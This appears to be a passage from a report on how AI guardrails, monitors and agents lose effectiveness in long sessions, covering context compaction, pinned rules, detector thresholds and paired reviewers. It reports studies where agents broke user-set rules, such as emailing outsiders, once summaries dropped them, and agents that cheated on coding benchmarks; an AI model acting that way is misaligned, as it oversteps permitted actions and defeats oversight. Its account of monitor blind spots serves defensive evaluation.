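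OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk cases, and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. Within long single conversations, that rate rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, it rose with GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% and 52%, respectively.

The announcement doesn't give the starting rates. If the 50% is relative, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of unsafe answers. The results also combine the effects of several changes, so we can't tell how much the summaries contributed to the gains across conversations.

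Reviewers rated the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, over more than 4,000 evaluations. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT unnecessarily cautious in a later conversation. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between responses with and without summaries. A harder test would use harmless conversations about distressing subjects.

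### Rules lost when software shortens the context

A model can also lose a rule during a long session. When an agent's history approaches its length limit, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out the rule, the agent continues without it.

Shiyang Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, used nine tasks to test whether seven models still followed a rule after their conversation was summarized. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, placed in the conversation rather than the system prompt. The models then did harmless work before receiving a request that would break the rule. They never broke the rule while it was in view, but broke it in 30% of sessions after one summary. When there was no rule, they did what was requested in 47% of sessions, since many of the requests were for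 ordinary actions.

Deletion of the rules explains these violations better than length does. In 81 of the sessions with summaries, the models never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but they broke 40% of the rules it had dropped. One model, GLM-5.1, never broke the rule when it could see the full context. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and 0% of the time when the rule was restored. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found the same difference in five models, which committed no violations when the summary kept the constraints.

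The remedy is to pin the rule, which means keeping an exact copy outside the summary and putting it back after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens. Agents with pinned rules committed no violations in 189 sessions, so the true rate in this test is probably below 2%. They also completed 99% of allowed requests in a separate test, so they weren't just refusing more. Putting the rule in a system prompt that the software preserves worked equally well.

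The 30% figure depends on the test's deliberately short summaries. Lowering the limit on their length from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%. Violations also rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 for prohibitions that the models had largely learned in training, such as the ban on deleting a live database.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that summaries also drop rules in more realistic work. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, although the instructions for writing summaries included keeping constraints. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 19% of users' instructions. They dropped 37% of instructions about what to leave alone, but only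 6% of those about what to build.

Salle and colleagues couldn't show that losing the rules caused more violations, because the agents that cheated had started before the first summary. The rise from 0% to 30% is therefore good evidence that deleting the rules can cause harm, but not an estimate of how often it does in practice.

Restoring a rule once isn't enough. In a test described in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent's search accidentally brought ten lost facts back into its context. The next two summaries kept all ten, but then the facts disappeared again. Pinning works only for rules that someone can state, and it doesn't help when a guardrail's instructions are still in its context but it misses a harmful passage.

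### Separate thresholds for each length

If a detector's threshold has become too strict for long text, an operator can set a different threshold for each range of lengths. The detector has to produce a score, such as the margin between "unsafe" and "safe". For each range, the operator scores harmless texts of that length and sets the threshold so that an acceptable share of them, perhaps 2%, would be flagged. This works whether the original threshold rose or the scores of all long texts fell.

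From short texts to LongGuard's longest texts, Llama Guard 3's hit rate falls from 66% to 15% and its false alarm rate falls from 8% to 2%. If we loosened its threshold on the longest texts until false alarms returned to 8%, the hit rate would rise to about 36%, assuming the scores for harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width. That would recover about two fifths of the drop in hit rate. The rest comes from lower sensitivity.

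GPT-OSS-SafeGuard would gain almost nothing, because its false-alarm rate was already about the same at both lengths. Monitors that give harmless records higher suspicion scores as the records get longer need a stricter threshold, which makes them miss more harmful records. When harmful and harmless records get the same scores, as in the longest records in *Paranoid Monitors*, no threshold can separate them.

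Setting a threshold also requires enough harmless texts. With 500 texts, a 2% false-alarm rate has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, and the operator needs that many for each text length. Any undetected harmful texts among them will raise the threshold. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* points out that radar engineers face a similar problem when they set thresholds from nearby background signals.

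### Which human measures carry over

Inserted test items, like the fictional weapons shown to airport screeners, can measure how well a guardrail works. A screener learns from each result, but a model's results help only if someone uses them to retrain it or change its threshold. Placing labelled examples in the context might shift the model's criterion, as a period of frequent targets does for people, but the operator would have to test this for each model.

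Test items are still valuable because misses are hard to find in real traffic. If one text in 1,000 is harmful and a guardrail catches 40% of them, a person who reads 1,000 unflagged texts will find fewer than one miss on average. When the harmful texts are inserted as test items, the operator already knows where they are.

The closest equivalent to a rest break for a language model is a fresh context, which most guardrails already get for every text. For an agent or monitor in a long session, a fresh context removes the accumulated harmless text, but it may also remove the rule or earlier evidence needed to recognise harm.

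Changing the reading order didn't help people who read mammograms, but it might help a model. Many guardrails detect harm best at the beginning and end of a text. A second reading that started halfway through, continued to the end and then went back to the beginning would move the middle passages to those positions. But reordering could make a conversation incoherent, and chunking would be a simpler way to achieve much the same thing.

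A second guardrail is useful when its errors differ from the first's. Suppose two guardrails each catch 60% of harmful texts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and the operator acts on a flag from either. If their errors are independent, together they catch 84% and wrongly flag about 10%, which raises d' from 1.9 to 2.3. If they make identical errors, the second adds nothing. All 15 configurations in LongGuard caught less of the harmful content in long text, so two guardrails that read the whole text would probably miss many of the same passages. It is better to pair a guardrail that reads the whole text with one that reads it in pieces.

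A second reader can catch what the first missed only by also seeing the texts that the first cleared. The second reader of a mammogram does this, and so finds cancers that the first reader missed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. This can remove false alarms, and people may well understand a user's intent better than a classifier does. But staff who see only flagged cases can't find the ones that the automated systems missed.

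### Checking the remedy

The operator should run the same harmful and harmless items with and without the remedy, at the lengths that occur in real use. The test should include short texts, because a remedy for long texts can make the check work less well on short ones. At 256 words, LongGuard's guardrails did slightly better on whole texts than with any chunk size. Some of the harmful items should depend on several distant passages for their harm, since a test where each harmful item has only one harmful passage will favour chunking.

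The padding should be real harmless text from the operator's own service, including the difficult parts that LongGuard removed. Some of it may be harmful, so people should read whatever the detector flags. If the detector flags 2% of 2,000 texts, they have only 40 to read. The operator should separately count outputs without a readable verdict and record what the system does when one occurs.

The operator then needs both error rates and a realistic base rate to decide whether the remedy is worth using. With the approximate rates from LongGuard, 10,000 documents of which 1% are harmful would give these results:

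| Method | Harmful documents caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 55 of 100 | about 1,680 | 3.2% |
| Chunking | 85 of 100 | about 2,910 | 2.8% |

Chunking catches 30 more harmful documents and raises about 1,240 more false alarms, or 41 for each extra document caught. It is worth using if a miss is more than 41 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of one in 1,000, it would raise over 400 false alarms for each extra document caught. If people have to check the flags, the operator should also count how many harmful documents they let through, because rare targets and frequent false alarms could make them miss more.

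The whole test has to be repeated whenever someone changes the guardrail, the monitor, the agent or the model that writes summaries. In Shiyang Chen's study, GLM-5.1 broke company-specific rules in 7% of sessions when it continued from its own summaries and in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's. Xu tested a remedy that gave monitors two records to compare and a rule for judging them. It kept working in long records for five models but not for the other two.
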